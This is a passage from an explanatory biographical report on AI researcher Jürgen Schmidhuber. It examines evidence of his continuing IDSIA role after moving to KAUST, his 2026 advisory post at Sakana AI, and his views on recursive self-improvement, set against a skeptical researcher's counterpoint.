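People can stay listed in a post after they stop working in it, so Schmidhuber's titles alone don't show whether he remained active in Lugano after he moved. In November 2021 he told applicants at KAUST that they could collaborate with "my separate team in Switzerland". The AlgoRNN grant funded at least part of that team until March 2024.

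In July 2024 USI listed two more projects under his name, NEUSYM (started in 2021) and AiChemist (started in 2023), as still in progress. AiChemist began when he was already at KAUST, so he was still taking on new work in Lugano. Its subject, explainable AI for molecules, is close to the artificial chemists he was promoting in Saudi Arabia. The list does not include either project's budget or staff.

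Schmidhuber's papers show the two teams working together. In 2024 Mingchen Zhuge of KAUST wrote a paper on groups of language-model agents with Louis Kirsch and Francesco Faccio, who had both worked with Schmidhuber on AlgoRNN's subject. Róbert Csordás and Kazuki Irie, also connected with AlgoRNN, were among Schmidhuber's co-authors at NeurIPS that year. But papers often appear a year or more after the work begins, and people go on publishing with a former supervisor after they leave, so these papers are weak evidence that a Lugano team still existed when they came out.

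Doctoral supervision would be a better test, but USI's July 2026 list of 34 doctoral students at IDSIA doesn't name their supervisors. Dylan Ashley and Aditya Ramesh are on it, and both have written papers with Schmidhuber, so he may well supervise or co-supervise them. He probably has a few students left in Lugano, but there is no sign of a large group.

He still uses the institute's name. In April 2026, an ICLR workshop programme entry, *Invited Talk # 1* (2026), gave his affiliation as "IDSIA & KAUST". A European Commission biography and a speaker's page for a June 2026 health conference in Munich also name both posts. In September he published *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) as Technical Note IDSIA-9-26, giving both affiliations and an IDSIA email address. The note is on his personal pages at IDSIA and is mostly a history of his own work, so he would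 not have needed a team or budget there to write it.

On balance, the IDSIA post was more than honorary until at least 2024, when he was still responsible for funded research in Lugano. Since then it has probably shrunk to some supervision and an affiliation that both sides find useful. There is no public information about how he divides his time between the two countries or whether IDSIA or its parent schools still pay him.

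### Sakana AI

On 24 September 2026 Schmidhuber became Chief Scientific Advisor at Sakana AI in Tokyo, "alongside his current positions", according to the company's *The Next Frontier* (2026). He was to travel to Tokyo regularly and help guide its new laboratory for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, including the methods it uses to do so.

David Ha, the company's chief executive, had written the 2018 paper *World Models* with Schmidhuber. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, so that a program can try out actions in simulation before it takes them. Ha founded Sakana AI in 2023 with Ren Ito and Llion Jones, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The company credits Schmidhuber's early work with shaping two of its systems. One, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is named partly after his 2003 design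 for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help.

He first appeared publicly in the role a month later, on 26 October, when he gave the keynote at a symposium in Tokyo and talked with Ha on stage. Sakana AI (2026) reported that more than 400 people attended. The company announced there that it would train its own language models from scratch, with a small first one planned for spring 2027. It describes him as directing research towards self-improvement and AI for the physical world. He also has posts in Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, and regular visits suit an adviser better than someone who runs a laboratory day to day.

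Schmidhuber expects AI to go far beyond human abilities, and talks about this with more enthusiasm than alarm. In 2023 he told Arab News that it would "eventually transcend humankind and even biology", and called it a privilege to witness the beginnings. In his September 2026 note he wrote that self-improving software had become practical, but that full self-improvement would also need hardware that improves itself. He had said in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, that this could lead to robots that build more robots and eventually to a "civilization of machines".

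In the same article, Zitong Yang doubted that AI was close to improving itself without people. Yang had just finished a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI. Yang said that humans still chose which part of the code the AI should work on, and that the AI could not yet judge its own results well enough, so the loop of self-improvement might stop after the first round.
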